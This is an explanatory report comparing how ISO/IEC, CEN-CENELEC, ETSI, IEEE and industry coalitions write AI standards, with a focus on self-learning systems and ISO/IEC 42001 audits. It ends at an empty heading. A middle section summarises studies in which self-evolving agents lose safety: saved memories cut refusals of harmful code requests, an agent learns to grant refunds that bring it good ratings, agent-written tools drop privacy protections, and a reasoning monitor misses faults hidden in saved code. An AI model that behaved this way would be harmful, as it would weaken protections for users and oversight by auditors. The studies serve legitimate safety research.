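# Safety benchmarks and audit criteria for self-learning AI: the work of ISO, IEEE, ETSI and industry coalitions compared

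## The bodies that write AI standards, and what they publish

A technical standard is a document in which a recognised body sets out requirements or guidance for a product, process or organisation. Following it is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it. Engineers have written standards for boilers and screw threads for well over a century, but the main international committee on artificial intelligence standards first met in April 2018.

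Self-learning AI systems fit awkwardly into this tradition. A self-learning system is one whose behaviour changes after release because it learns from new data or experience, such as a fraud detector that a bank retrains every week. An accurate test report on that detector may be out of date within a week. Standards bodies and industry coalitions have responded with test methods, benchmarks, audits of the developer's management, continuous auditing, ethics certificates, and rules for approving changes in advance. These differ considerably in what they require of a developer and in how much legal weight they carry. Much of that difference depends on who wrote the document and under what procedure.

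### Who belongs, and who votes

ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 is the international committee for AI standards. It is a subcommittee of JTC 1, the joint technical committee on information technology run by ISO (the International Organization for Standardization) and the IEC (the International Electrotechnical Commission). Countries join through their national standards bodies, such as ANSI for the United States or DIN for Germany, either as participating members, which must vote, or as observers. In December 2020 ISO listed 31 participating and 16 observing members. An ISO notice on joint working groups gives the voting principle as "one country, one vote", so Ireland's vote counts as much as China's. Ireland and China both supply leaders of SC 42's working groups, according to the committee's history (ISO/IEC JTC 1, 2024).

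Companies can take part in SC 42 only through national mirror committees, which settle each country's position on each draft. India's mirror committee is LITD 30, run by the standards body BIS. A multinational with offices in ten countries can in principle argue its case in ten mirror committees, so giving countries equal votes does not guarantee that all interests have equal influence.

CEN and CENELEC are the European counterparts of ISO and the IEC, and JTC 21 is their joint committee on AI. Their members are again national bodies, but larger countries' votes count for more. Under the current internal regulations of CEN-CENELEC (2026), a European standard passes in CEN if 55% of the votes cast are in favour and the countries in favour hold at least 65% of the population of all the countries voting. CENELEC requires a simple majority of votes and 71% of the weighted votes. When the European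 Commission has requested a standard in support of a law, the secretariat counts the votes of all members and then separately counts those of a class the regulations call "Blue-type" members. If the two results differ and discussion doesn't resolve the difference, the Blue-type result stands.

ETSI, the European Telecommunications Standards Institute, lets organisations join directly. Its directives list manufacturers, network operators, universities, consultancies, users and government departments among its membership categories. Under the September 2026 edition (ETSI, 2026), organisations established in the European postal and telecommunications area can become full members, and those from elsewhere can become associate members. The annex that sets members' financial contributions also sets the weight of their votes, and a proposal needs 71% of the weighted votes cast. Associates vote on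 most matters, but not on documents meant for regulatory use by the European Union. Companies may write a European Standard, ETSI's highest rank of document, but only national standards bodies vote on its adoption.

The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional society based in the United States, develops standards through its Standards Association, IEEE SA. IEEE SA's *Standards Board Bylaws* distinguish an individual method, in which people take part based on their own qualifications and experience, from an entity method, in which representatives may act on their employer's instructions. Ordinary participants in an individual working group pay no membership fee, but anyone voting in the final ballot must either belong to IEEE SA or pay a fee for that ballot. In an entity working group, only organisations that have joined IEEE SA can vote.

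IEEE SA also has the most explicit rules against capture. Every participant must disclose employers and sponsors. IEEE SA's *Standards Board Operations Manual* caps any single interest category, such as producers or users, at one-third of the balloting group. How well the cap works depends on how individuals classify themselves. If one company's people dominate a group, the default remedy is to merge their votes into one.

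An industry coalition is a group of companies, often with some universities and non-profits, that publishes its own documents but isn't a recognised standards body. Examples include MLCommons, which runs AI benchmarks, and the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers. A coalition writes its own charter, so its members, in many cases paying members, make the decisions. No outside rule requires it to hold a public enquiry or answer critics. It can therefore work faster, and it works closely with the people who build the systems.

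Some arrangements fall between formal standards bodies and industry coalitions. Any four ETSI members can propose an Industry Specification Group. The Director-General may set up the group for up to two years at a time, and non-members can join by signing an agreement. The group may not do work that the European Commission has mandated, and it should avoid health, safety and consumer questions. A coalition's text can also enter the formal system later. IEEE SA adopts specifications from industry consortia, keeps the original wording and puts its own revisions in the front matter or an annex.

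### From proposal to publication

ISO/IEC 42105, guidance on human oversight of AI systems, is an example of how the international process works. At a meeting in Berlin in April 2023, SC 42 agreed to ballot the idea as a new work item. According to BIS, once a majority of member countries approves a proposal, experts registered in a working group write a working draft. The text then goes to all member countries, first as a committee draft, then as a Draft International Standard (DIS) and finally as a Final Draft International Standard (FDIS). At each of these steps, the mirror committees submit opinions, which the drafters must address. Resolving ballot comments is heavy work, and in late 2022 SC 42 set up a separate group to handle the logistics.

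The two late ballots, on the DIS and the FDIS, decide whether a draft becomes a standard. A DIS needs approval from at least 75% of the member bodies casting a vote, according to ISO's monthly bulletin (ISO, 2026), and so does an FDIS. For lesser decisions, the ISO/IEC Directives, the rulebook for this work, default to a simple majority of the participating members voting. The Directives have just changed. Rossi (2026), in *Upcoming publication of a single aligned edition of the ISO/IEC Directives*, told ISO's committees that one common set of rules would apply from 5 October 2026, replacing the separate supplements that ISO, the IEC and JTC 1 had each maintained.

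ISO tracks every project with a stage code. Stage 20 means drafting, 30 the committee draft, 40 the DIS, 50 the final vote and 60 publication. By June 2026, more than three years after the Berlin meeting, ISO had ISO/IEC 42105 at stage 50.00, the start of the final step. The other four proposals that SC 42 sent to ballot at that meeting had fared no better:

| Proposal sent to ballot in April 2023 | Position in June 2026 |
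|---|---|
| Human oversight of AI systems (42105) | Final draft |
| Societal and ethical concerns (22443) | Final draft |
| Statistical tests of neural-network robustness (24029-3) | DIS vote closed |
| AI methods and capabilities (42102) | DIS vote open |
| Functional safety requirements (22440-1) | Committee draft |

Other SC 42 projects have moved only a little faster. The committee agreed to ballot the proposal for ISO/IEC 42005, its standard on AI impact assessment, in April 2022, and the standard came out in 2025. Three years is a reasonable estimate for developing a standard, and four is common enough that IEEE SA's rules give a project four years before its authorisation lapses, unless the Standards Board extends it.

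Drafting and answering comments take up most of the three years, and voting only a small part. In Europe the public enquiry on a draft lasts 12 weeks and the formal vote 8, but a committee can skip the formal vote if the enquiry goes well and no comments led to technical changes. An IEEE ballot runs for at least 30 days, alongside a 60-day public review in which anyone can comment. The ballot succeeds if three-quarters of the balloting group return a vote and three-quarters of those voting yes or no approve. A "no" without a written comment is left out when the approval rate is calculated.

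ETSI has a much shorter process for its lower-ranking documents. A technical committee approves a specification without a public enquiry or a ballot of the wider membership. It then has 14 days to send the specification to the secretariat, which has 30 days to publish it. This speed is an advantage for a subject that moves as fast as AI, although fewer people have the chance to object.

### What each rank of document may demand

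Standards writers show how binding a provision is by their choice of verb. "Shall" marks a requirement, "should" a recommendation and "may" a permission. Someone who claims to follow a standard must meet every applicable "shall" but can depart from a "should" for good reason. A document's rank determines how many requirements it can contain and how firmly they displace other texts.

A full standard ranks above the other documents these bodies publish. European Standards (ENs) are voluntary to use, but once CEN-CENELEC members approve one through the ordinary procedure, every member, including any that voted against it, must adopt it as a national standard and withdraw any conflicting national standard, normally within six months. While an EN is being developed, members also agree not to publish competing national texts, a commitment called "standstill". ISO standards carry no comparable duty,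 but they are often adopted in Europe under agreements such as the Vienna Agreement, which lets ISO and CEN approve one text in parallel.

A technical specification (TS) can also contain requirements, but it ranks lower than a standard. Conflicting national standards may remain in force alongside it, and two specifications on the same subject may compete. CEN-CENELEC use the format for "evolving technologies" and as a fallback when a draft standard fails to win enough support. A specification published where a standard might have been expected therefore reflects either a young field or a disagreement, and readers cannot tell which from the title page.

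A technical report (TR) is informative. It can survey methods or collect cases, but nobody can conform to it because it contains no requirements. It needs only a simple majority of CEN-CENELEC members for approval and has no fixed lifetime. A guide is also informative in the CEN-CENELEC system.

ETSI also publishes ETSI Standards and ETSI Guides, which go to a 60-day vote of its members, and Group Specifications and Group Reports, which come from its Industry Specification Groups. IEEE SA also publishes trial-use standards for technology so new that the concepts are still settling. These expire after three years, and comments received in that time are used in preparing any permanent version. Industry frameworks are not part of the ranking. A coalition may include "shall" statements as strict as any in an ISO text, but they bind only those who have agreed to them.

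Review periods matter more for self-learning systems than for a material such as steel. CEN-CENELEC committees must review a European Standard at least every five years and a specification every three. A system that retrains weekly goes through about 150 versions between reviews of a specification. A committee also cannot quickly correct an outdated number, because an amendment to a European Standard must follow the same procedure as the original text, including the enquiry and vote, unless the Technical Board shortens the periods in an urgent case. This is one good reason to put stable duties in a standard and keep test sets and numerical limits in something easier to replace.

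### Tests, thresholds and audits

CEN's *European Standards and conformity assessment*, a guidance page for committees, gives "at least 300 h watertight" as an example of an exact requirement and "safe" as an example of a vague one. Making a standard checkable mostly means replacing requirements like "safe" with ones as exact as the 300-hour example, and that takes several tools.

A steel pressure vessel for use at 10 bar illustrates the difference between a test method and an acceptance threshold (the figures are invented). Under the test method, a laboratory fills the vessel with water, expels the air, raises the pressure to 15 bar, holds it there for 30 minutes, reads the gauge and inspects the welds. Two competent laboratories that follow the method should get the same reading. The vessel passes if it meets a separate acceptance threshold of no visible leak and a pressure drop of no more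 than 0.1 bar.

An audit criterion is a requirement against which an auditor compares evidence. For pressure vessels, it might require the manufacturer to test every vessel before dispatch, use gauges calibrated within the past year and keep the records for ten years. The auditor can check this without touching a vessel, by reading calibration certificates and asking for the test records that match a few serial numbers. A factory can therefore fail the audit because a calibration lapsed, even if its vessels are sound. It can also pass in a week when several vessels failed the pressure test, as long as it caught and scrapped them.

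A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare systems or versions. For pressure vessels, it might be the bursting pressure per kilogram of steel, measured the same way on twenty designs. This ranks the designs, but somebody still has to decide whether the best one is good enough to install in a school.

The same division applies to the bank's fraud detector. The test method is to run the detector on 10,000 past transactions that were not in its training data and count the frauds it misses. The threshold might be a maximum miss rate of 2%. A test and a threshold are nearly enough for a vessel, because steel changes slowly, but for a system that retrains every week they cover only one version. The audit criterion has to cover later versions, for instance by requiring the bank to repeat the test after each retraining and block any version that fails.

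Conformity assessment means showing that something meets specified requirements. CEN breaks it into five functions: selecting what to examine, gathering evidence, reviewing its adequacy, deciding, and attesting to the result. The assessment is first-party if the manufacturer does it, second-party if a purchaser does, and third-party if an independent body does. Certification is by definition third-party, so a developer that has checked its own system can issue a declaration but cannot call it a certificate.

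In accreditation, a national body examines whether a laboratory or certifier is competent and impartial, using a standard for each kind of work: ISO/IEC 17025 for testing laboratories, ISO/IEC 17065 for bodies that certify products, and ISO/IEC 17021-1 for bodies that certify management systems (how an organisation sets policy, manages risk and corrects itself). Accreditation covers only the activities named in its scope, so a laboratory accredited only for pressure tests is not accredited to test software. In EU law, a notified body is an assessor designated by a national authority for cases where a product law requires a third party.

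European committees generally may not specify in a product standard who must assess whether a product conforms. Under CEN's neutrality principle, first parties (the developer), second parties (the customer) and third parties (an independent body) must all be able to use the standard. Any rule on who must assess goes into a separate document, though the Commission can ask for exceptions. Whether an AI developer may assess its own product is therefore usually decided by a law, a buyer or a certification scheme, not by the standard.

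### How a voluntary document comes to bind

A standard gains force when someone with power over the developer requires it or relies on it. A customer can write it into a contract, which makes departing from it a breach. A public authority can require certification from bidders, and a large company can require it from suppliers, so a small firm may need certification to win business even when the law doesn't demand it. An insurer can ask about standards before it sets a premium or agrees to cover a risk. In a negligence case, a court may treat a published standard as evidence of what a careful developer would have done, though compliance rarely settles the matter and a judge can find that a whole industry was careless. Legislators have the strongest tool, because a statute can require a named standard or reward those who follow it. EU law, for example, presumes that a product that follows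 a cited harmonised standard meets the legal requirements the standard covers. A coalition's framework can gain force in most of the same ways, but legislators will usually hesitate to delegate to a group whose members are the companies being regulated.

Those whom a standard binds in this way often have to pay to read it. CEN and CENELEC give their national members the exclusive right to publish and distribute European standards, and sales help fund the system. ISO and the IEC also sell most of their texts, though in April 2023 SC 42 supported a request to make ISO/IEC 22989, its vocabulary of AI terms, free. ETSI provides its documents free of charge.

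| Body | Who votes | Main documents | Free to read? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 | National bodies, one vote each | International Standard, TS, TR | Mostly sold |
| CEN-CENELEC JTC 21 | European national bodies, weighted votes | EN, TS, TR | Mostly sold, through national bodies |
| ETSI | The committee for a TS or TR; all voting members for an ETSI Standard; national bodies for an EN | EN, ETSI Standard, TS, TR, Group Specification | Yes |
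| IEEE SA | Individuals or organisations, one vote each | Standard, trial-use standard | Mostly sold; some AI ethics standards free |
| Industry coalition | Members, under its own charter | Benchmark, framework, specification | Usually |

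## What self-learning means, and why it prompts new standards

Suppose a hospital uses an AI model to sort arriving emergency patients into urgent and non-urgent, and the supplier retrains it every week on the latest records. The model's sensitivity, the share of urgent cases it catches, was 95% at release, and the required minimum is 92%. The release test covers only one version, and the hospital needs to know that each new version still reaches 92%. Whether a standard or law helps with that depends partly on how it defines learning.

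### Three definitions

The vocabulary standard ISO/IEC 22989 (ISO/IEC, 2022) defines continuous learning as "incremental training" of an AI system "on an ongoing basis during the operation phase" of its life cycle, and lists continual learning and lifelong learning as synonyms. Under this definition, training must continue while the system is in use, and each round must build on the last. The definition applies regardless of who starts the training or whether anyone checks the result. The standard covers retraining in a separate clause, which suggests that retraining and continuous learning are meant to be different things.

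Article 3(1) of the EU AI Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that operates with some autonomy, infers from its inputs how to generate outputs such as predictions or decisions, and "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment". The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) explain that adaptiveness refers to self-learning capabilities that let a system's behaviour change during use, so that the same input may later produce a different result. This wording describes changes in behaviour, but doesn't mention training or specify which part of the system has to change.

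Adaptiveness is also optional because the definition uses the word "may". A system that never changes after release is still an AI system if it meets the rest of the definition. A supplier can't avoid the Act by freezing its model, and Article 3(1) gives self-learning models no special status. The guidelines are not binding, and the European Commission notes that only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation.

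Article 15(4) of the Act, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, covers high-risk AI systems that "continue to learn" once they are on sale or in use. Providers must develop these systems to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that "possibly biased outputs" influence the input for future operations, which the Act calls a feedback loop. They must also take suitable measures against any loops that remain. Emergency triage is one of the Act's high-risk uses, so these duties apply to the hospital's supplier if weekly retraining counts as continuing to learn.

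The Act doesn't define "continue to learn", and its sentence on feedback loops is narrow. If retraining makes the triage model worse at spotting a rare condition, and the model's own outputs played no part, there is no feedback loop to control. The supplier would still have to meet the more general duty in Article 15(4) to make the system resilient to errors and faults. That paragraph also sets no metric, limit or retesting interval. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal challenges and shortcomings in Article 15's rules on robustness. *What Article 15 actually asks for*, from the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded, calls the feedback-loop duty the article's "most under-documented obligation".

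### Five hard cases

The three definitions lead to different classifications of systems that people commonly describe as learning. The classifications below are based only on the definitions' wording, and lawyers could dispute several of them.

| Case | Continuous learning (ISO/IEC 22989) | Adaptiveness (Article 3(1)) | "Continue to learn" (Article 15(4)) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed model, drifting data | No | No | No |
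| Scheduled retraining | Yes, if each round builds on the last | Doubtful if people run each step | Probably |
| Online weight updates | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Agent with fixed weights that stores memories or writes tools | Probably not | Yes | Probably |
| Model that helps to train its successor | No | No | Arguable if the successor replaces it in the same system |

A system that updates its weights while in use is clearly self-learning. Weights are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts, and some systems adjust them after every batch of data, with no separate release. A model with fixed weights does not learn, since the same input still gives the same output, but if the data it receives changes over time, its performance can fall as far as it would after a bad retraining. A rule that applied only to learning systems would miss this.

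Scheduled retraining, as with the triage model, is harder to classify. If the supplier starts each week from last week's weights, the training is incremental and the ISO/IEC definition fits. If the supplier trains a new model from scratch on all the records, "incremental" no longer fits well, although the hospital sees the same weekly change. In discussing adaptiveness, the guidelines refer to a system's ability to "automatically learn". A pipeline that collects records, retrains the model and installs the new version without human help matches that description. If engineers carry out each step, the supplier could argue that they changed the system and it did not change itself. This argument is weaker under Article 15(4), because biased outputs get into the training data whether or not an engineer starts the run. Whether a new version needs a new assessment is a separate question, which depends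 on whether the change counts as a substantial modification.

An AI agent, here a language model that uses software tools to carry out tasks, can learn while its weights stay fixed. It might save notes on how it completed a task and have them added to its instructions for later tasks, or write a small program and keep it for reuse. Researchers call such systems self-evolving agents. The ISO/IEC term "continuous learning" probably doesn't cover them, because it is defined as training of an AI *system*, and these agents learn without training in the usual sense. The saved notes are arguably part of the system, but calling their addition "training" stretches the word. The standard's term "autonomy" doesn't cover all of these agents either. It applies to systems that can modify their own goal or intended domain of use without outside control, which an agent that saves notes may not be able to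 do.

The EU terms suit these agents better. The agents' behaviour changes in use, which is all that adaptiveness requires. The wording on feedback loops fits them more literally than it fits the triage model, because an agent's earlier output becomes part of its later input.

A model can also help train its successor, for example by writing or grading the training data. The model in use doesn't change. If the successor is a separate product, none of the three definitions applies, even if the successor inherits its predecessor's mistakes. If the successor replaces the model in the same triage system, the process is hard to distinguish from scheduled retraining on the model's own outputs, so Article 15(4) would arguably apply.

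### Why a test result goes stale

Drift could push the triage model below its minimum even if the supplier never retrained it. If one-fifth of urgent patients have respiratory infections, and the model catches 87% of those and 97% of all other urgent cases, its overall sensitivity is 95%. If a bad flu season raises the respiratory share to three-fifths, overall sensitivity falls to 91%, even though the model still catches the same percentage of each kind of case. Drift can also change which answers are correct. If a new virus had early symptoms that looked mild, some patients whom doctors would previously have sent home would now count as urgent.

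Retraining is the usual remedy for drift, but it can cause forgetting. The model uses the same weights for old and new cases, so adjusting them for new cases can make it worse at old ones. After retraining on a winter of mostly respiratory patients, the triage model might miss more cases of heatstroke. The supplier wouldn't notice until summer if its test set also came from the winter.

Feedback loops are harder to spot because they can corrupt the test as well as the model. EU AI Regulation Decoded gives the example of a screening tool that receives outcomes only for the candidates it advanced. Suppose 1,000 urgent patients arrive at the hospital and the model misses 50. Twenty of them return sicker, and doctors correct their records. The other 30 go elsewhere and remain recorded as non-urgent. The next version trains on those 30 wrong labels. If the hospital tests the model on the same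 records, it finds 970 urgent patients, of whom the model caught 950, and calculates a sensitivity of about 98%, when the true figure is still 95%. To avoid this, somebody has to follow up a sample of the patients the model classed as non-urgent.

Small losses can also add up even when no single retraining causes a large drop. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026), a survey, notes that losing 1% of safety compliance per generation amounts to a loss of about 40% after 50 generations. This figure is calculated (0.99 to the power of 50 is about 0.6), not measured in a real system. If the triage model lost 1% of its sensitivity at each retraining, it would be at 92.2% after three weeks and 91.3% after four. Each weekly drop would be less than one percentage point, so a supplier that compared each version only with the previous one might not be alarmed. Comparing every version with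 the fixed minimum avoids this problem. Real losses need not be this regular, and retraining often improves a model. The survey also cites work in which safety seemed manageable up to a threshold and then collapsed.

### Experiments on systems that keep learning

Developers train language models to refuse some requests, such as requests for malware. Several experiments in 2025 and 2026 tested whether this safety behaviour survives further learning. They showed that learning from harmless material can damage behaviour that nobody meant to change. The experiments used language models and agents rather than clinical classifiers, so their results are weak evidence of how fast a triage model would degrade.

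In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) studied changes to four parts of an agent: its model, memory, tools and workflow. For the model, they tested systems that had trained on tasks they generated themselves, most fairly small by current standards. All gave fewer safe responses after training than before. In a separate run of 200 training steps, tested for safety every ten steps, the share of safe responses drifted downwards. The decline occurred even when the generated data contained nothing explicitly harmful, so a filter for harmful training data would not have prevented it. Additional safety training raised one model's safe-response rate from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its original level. These tests are the closest evidence here on models that train their successors, since each round used material the model itself had produced.

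The reported effect of memory was larger. Shao and colleagues had a coding agent with fixed weights solve ordinary software problems for three rounds and save the strategies it derived from them. They then asked it for harmful code, with and without the saved strategies in its instructions. With the strategies, refusals fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, and the agent produced the harmful code 20.6% of the time, up from 0.6%. When they told the agent to treat its memories only as reference material, refusals rose to 66.9%.

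The decline was sometimes abrupt. In a simulated customer-service job of 100 rounds, an agent's behaviour was stable until round 60 and then deteriorated. According to the logs, it had recently granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and then begun to associate refunds with good ratings. Shao and colleagues used only ten test queries at each check, so the exact timing is unreliable. But a single interaction between two tests was apparently enough to make the earlier result misleading.

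In the tool experiment, agents received 25 pairs of tasks. The first task in each pair was harmless, such as unpacking a file archive, and gave the agent a reason to write a tool. The second was similar but had a security risk, such as an archive built to overwrite system files. Across eight models, agents behaved unsafely in 65.5% of cases on average, and in 76% with the worst model. These rates cover only agents that could reuse their tools, so they don't show how much of the problem came from the reuse. The workflow experiment did include a before-and-after comparison, in which the refusal rate for harmful requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6% after 20 rounds of automatic optimisation for coding performance. The new workflow looked innocuous because it only generated three answers and combined them, but the combining step tended to favour the most detailed answer, which was sometimes the most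 harmful.

A sceptic could say that memories make an agent's instructions longer, and that length alone confuses models. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, tested this directly. They took seven models with fixed weights, let agents built on them store experience from harmless tasks only, and then measured how often the agents went along with harmful requests. With experience stored in advance, the rate rose for every model on all three benchmarks, by between 1.8 and 14 percentage points. In a further test, the agents stored experience as they went along. The researchers then replaced that experience with extra system instructions of the same length. The results on BrowserART, a benchmark of harmful tasks for web-browsing agents, were:

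| Model | Before (harmful requests carried out) | With stored experience | With longer instructions only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37% | 51% | 38% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 17% | 22% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48% | 64% | 49% |
| Qwen3-235B | 39% | 51% | 41% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65% | 79% | 68% |

Length accounts for very little of the increase. Zhao and colleagues attribute the rest to the content of the experience, which mostly shows ways to complete a task and includes few if any examples of declining one. When they added experience of refusing harmful tasks to correct this, the agents became safer but also refused more harmless requests. A standard that tested only for harmful behaviour would miss those extra refusals.

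In *SEABench*, Das, Viswanathan and colleagues (2026) tested whether an agent would fail safety tests even without learning. They built a simulated personal assistant with access to a fictional user's email, calendar, health records and finances. Some copies of the agent could revise their instructions, memory procedures or tools during a series of ordinary tasks, while others could not. The researchers then switched learning off and gave all the copies the same safety tests. The copies that had learned failed 316 of 720 tests (43.9%), and the others failed none.

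That zero is largely a result of how the researchers chose the tests. An automated search rewrote the tasks several times, looking for versions that the learning agent failed and its twin passed. Across all the versions tried, the learning agents failed 1,105 of 3,435 attempts (32%) and their twins failed 833 (24%). These rates are a better guide to the size of the effect, although a search for failures doesn't represent ordinary use either. Learning also raised task completion on the 720 tests from 35.7% to 47.2%.

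Agents that could revise their tools did worst, failing 55.8% of the selected tests, compared with 38.8% for those that revised their instructions and 37.1% for those that revised their memory. One agent had removed private details by default, but then wrote a tool that removed them only on request. Das and colleagues also built a monitor that read one model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. It caught 88.9% of the harmful outputs from memory changes but only 54.8% of those from tools, because the reasoning can look harmless when the fault is in saved code. Auditors therefore have to examine the tools such an agent has written as well as its conversations.

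### What prompted the standards

These experiments support the case for new standards, but the standards bodies did not base their case on them. ISO/IEC 42001 (ISO/IEC, 2023), the standard for AI management systems, came out before all of them. Its introduction notes that systems with continuous learning need special consideration because their behaviour changes during use. ETSI's *Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment for AI-enabled systems* (2026) gives a similar reason, citing frequent model updates and changes in data sources. Its references cover auditing, medical-device software and regulation, and include none of the experiments. When it launched the specification, ETSI (2026) announced that "traditional point-in-time audits are no longer sufficient". This is a reasonable engineering judgement, but ETSI did not present measurements of how quickly audits go out of date.

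Help Net Security's *Audits for AI systems that keep changing* reports that security teams often rely on documents that describe how a system worked months earlier. AIQI's undated *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) about ISO/IEC 42001* states that no widely adopted standard fully addresses drift or consistent performance during retraining, though the page may predate ETSI's specification. ISO/IEC 5338, on the AI life cycle, does include continuous validation and retraining among its processes, according to iTeh Standards' *AI system life cycle processes*.

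The law is the reason for new standards that ETSI documents most fully. Its specification lists the AI Act's duties on risk management, technical documentation, quality management, conformity assessment and monitoring after release, and argues that providers need a way to show they are meeting these duties continuously. Recital 155 of the Act, reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu, supports part of this argument by giving the risks from systems that continue to learn as one reason for monitoring after release. ETSI concedes that the Act does not mandate continuous auditing, but expects future harmonised standards to require continuous assessment. This forecast comes from an organisation with its own method to promote. ETSI's stated reasons refer to the Act's duties and not its staged deadlines, so any claim that the deadlines drove the timing is an inference.

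Evidence of demand from buyers is thinner. ETSI says that customers, regulators and society at large want assurance, and it includes customer demands among the requirements that a continuous audit can check. ISO/IEC refers more generally to the expectations of interested parties. Neither cites a contract, tender or survey. ETSI does not mention insurers in its statement of reasons. They have an obvious interest, since a model can change after the test used to price its policy, but that too is an inference.

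The agent incidents of 2026 came too late to have prompted either document, since ETSI published its specification in January of that year, but they could influence later revisions. An incident supports the case for standards on self-learning only if the agent had changed since its last test. If an agent exceeds its instructions on its first day in use, the original test was inadequate, and more frequent testing of the same kind would not have helped.

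## Auditing the organisation: ISO/IEC 42001 and its family

If each retraining can put a test report out of date, an alternative is to examine the organisation that does the retraining. ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for AI management systems, takes this approach. Organisations of any size that develop, provide or use AI can apply it. SC 42 has built several other documents around it.

| Document | Intended for | Content | Position in December 2026 |
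|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Organisations that make or use AI | Requirements for the management system | Published December 2023 |
| ISO/IEC 42005 | The same organisations | Guidance on impact assessment | Published 2025 |
| ISO/IEC 42006 | Certifiers | Extra rules for audits against 42001 | Published July 2025 |
| ISO/IEC 5338 | Development and purchasing teams | Life-cycle processes | Published December 2023 |
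| ISO/IEC 42007 | Designers of certification schemes | Guidance on assessing AI systems themselves | Draft; comment period ended in November 2026 |
| ISO/IEC 26741 | Anyone assessing an AI system | How to describe the system under assessment | Proposal; vote closed in July 2026 |

### How the management system works

ISO/IEC 42001 has the same clause structure as ISO 9001 on quality and ISO/IEC 27001 on information security, so a company that already follows one of those can extend its existing system to AI. All three follow a plan-do-check-act cycle. Most of the detail in ISO/IEC 42001, which India adopted unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *IS/ISO/IEC 42001:2023* (2024), is about planning.

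The organisation first chooses the scope. A company with ten AI products might include only one, so a certificate is of little use until the reader has checked what it covers. The organisation then writes its own criteria for telling acceptable risks from unacceptable ones, as the standard provides none. For each system or group of systems, it identifies the risks, estimates their consequences for itself, individuals and society, judges their likelihood where possible, and compares the results with its criteria.

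A separate impact assessment covers how the system's deployment, intended use and foreseeable misuse could affect people outside the organisation, whether individuals, groups or societies. The organisation must take the results into account in its risk assessment. Otherwise, it could treat harm to outsiders as minor because that harm would have little effect on the organisation itself.

The organisation next chooses its controls, which are measures that keep a risk at its current level or change it. It must compare its choices with the 38 controls in Annex A to check that it has not missed a necessary one. The annex includes an AI policy, a channel for reporting concerns, records of where data came from, and event logs kept while the system is in use. No control in the annex is compulsory in itself. The organisation lists the controls it considers necessary in a statement of applicability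 and justifies each one it includes or leaves out, for example because its risk assessment found no need for it. Designated managers then approve the plan and accept the remaining risk.

The other three parts of the cycle are shorter. The organisation operates its controls, decides what to measure and when, conducts internal audits, and has top management review the results. If it fails to meet a requirement, which the standard calls a nonconformity, it must correct the failure, deal with the consequences, look for the cause and check whether the same thing could happen elsewhere. The standard doesn't set intervals for audits, reviews or repeat assessments, so the organisation chooses them.

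### What it requires of systems that learn in use

The main clauses of ISO/IEC 42001 do not mention continuous learning, so the main requirements for self-learning systems come from its general rules on change. Clause 8.1 requires the organisation to control planned changes, review the consequences of unintended ones and mitigate any adverse effects. On a natural reading, this covers both retraining that goes wrong and an agent with fixed weights whose saved notes alter its behaviour. The ISO/IEC definition of continuous learning probably does not cover the second case.

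Two other clauses determine when the organisation must repeat its assessments. It must repeat the risk assessment at planned intervals or when significant changes "are proposed or occur", and the impact assessment when significant changes "are proposed to occur". Read literally, these clauses require a new risk assessment but no new impact assessment when a system's behaviour changes through learning without anyone proposing the change. The difference in wording may be a drafting slip. A bigger problem is that the standard doesn't define "significant". A bank that retrains its fraud detector every week could treat every retraining as significant and reassess 52 times a year, or treat none as significant and reassess once.

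In the Bureau of Indian Standards edition, the most specific passage on learning is in Annex B, the guidance on implementing the controls. It says that an organisation using continuous learning should monitor whether the system still meets its design goals and works as intended on live data. Monitoring can also show when drift has made it necessary to retrain a model that doesn't learn continuously. The organisation should consider what values are acceptable for each performance measure, such as the F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms in one figure. The organisation picks the F1 value its system has to reach.

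All of this is guidance, and an organisation doesn't have to explain departures from it in its statement of applicability. The corresponding control in Annex A uses "shall" only to require that the organisation define and document what the system needs for ongoing operation, which "should" include monitoring, repairs, updates and support. An auditor has no minimum test frequency or score to check the organisation's plan against, and so has to judge whether the plan makes sense for the organisation's risks.

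### A certification audit

An organisation can follow ISO/IEC 42001 without being certified. If it wants a certificate, it hires a certifier that works under ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for bodies that certify management systems. The 2015 edition of that standard divides the first audit into two stages and sets a three-year certification cycle.

Suppose the bank applies for a certificate covering its fraud detector. In stage 1 the auditors mostly read documents, including the scope, the risk criteria, the statement of applicability and the internal audit reports. They decide whether the bank is ready for stage 2 and point out weaknesses that would count as nonconformities there. In stage 2 they check whether the bank does what its documents describe. They interview the engineers who run the retraining, watch them work and ask for records.

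Auditors examine only a sample of the evidence. Suppose the bank released 52 versions last year, three of them without the test that its own procedure requires. If the auditors pick eight versions at random, they have about a 60% chance of missing all three. Experienced auditors can do better by looking first at weeks when something unusual happened, such as a staff absence or a rushed release. Even so, a clean report doesn't establish that the bank tested every version.

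A nonconformity is major if it affects the management system's ability to achieve its intended results, and minor if it does not. One skipped test might be minor, while having no working release test would be major. Several minor nonconformities with the same cause can add up to a major one. The bank has to analyse the causes and propose corrections. The certifier can accept a plan for correcting minor nonconformities, but it must verify that the bank has carried out the corrections for major ones before it grants the certificate. If it cannot do so within six months of the end of stage 2, it has to repeat that stage. People who took no part in the audit decide whether to grant the certificate.

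The certifier then returns at least once a calendar year for a surveillance audit. This is smaller than the first audit but always covers internal audits, management reviews, complaints and changes. The first surveillance audit must take place within 12 months of the certification decision. Before the three years are up, the certifier reviews the whole system again in a recertification audit. It can also visit at short notice, for instance after a complaint. A detector that retrains weekly goes through about 50 versions between two annual visits.

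### Rules for the certifiers

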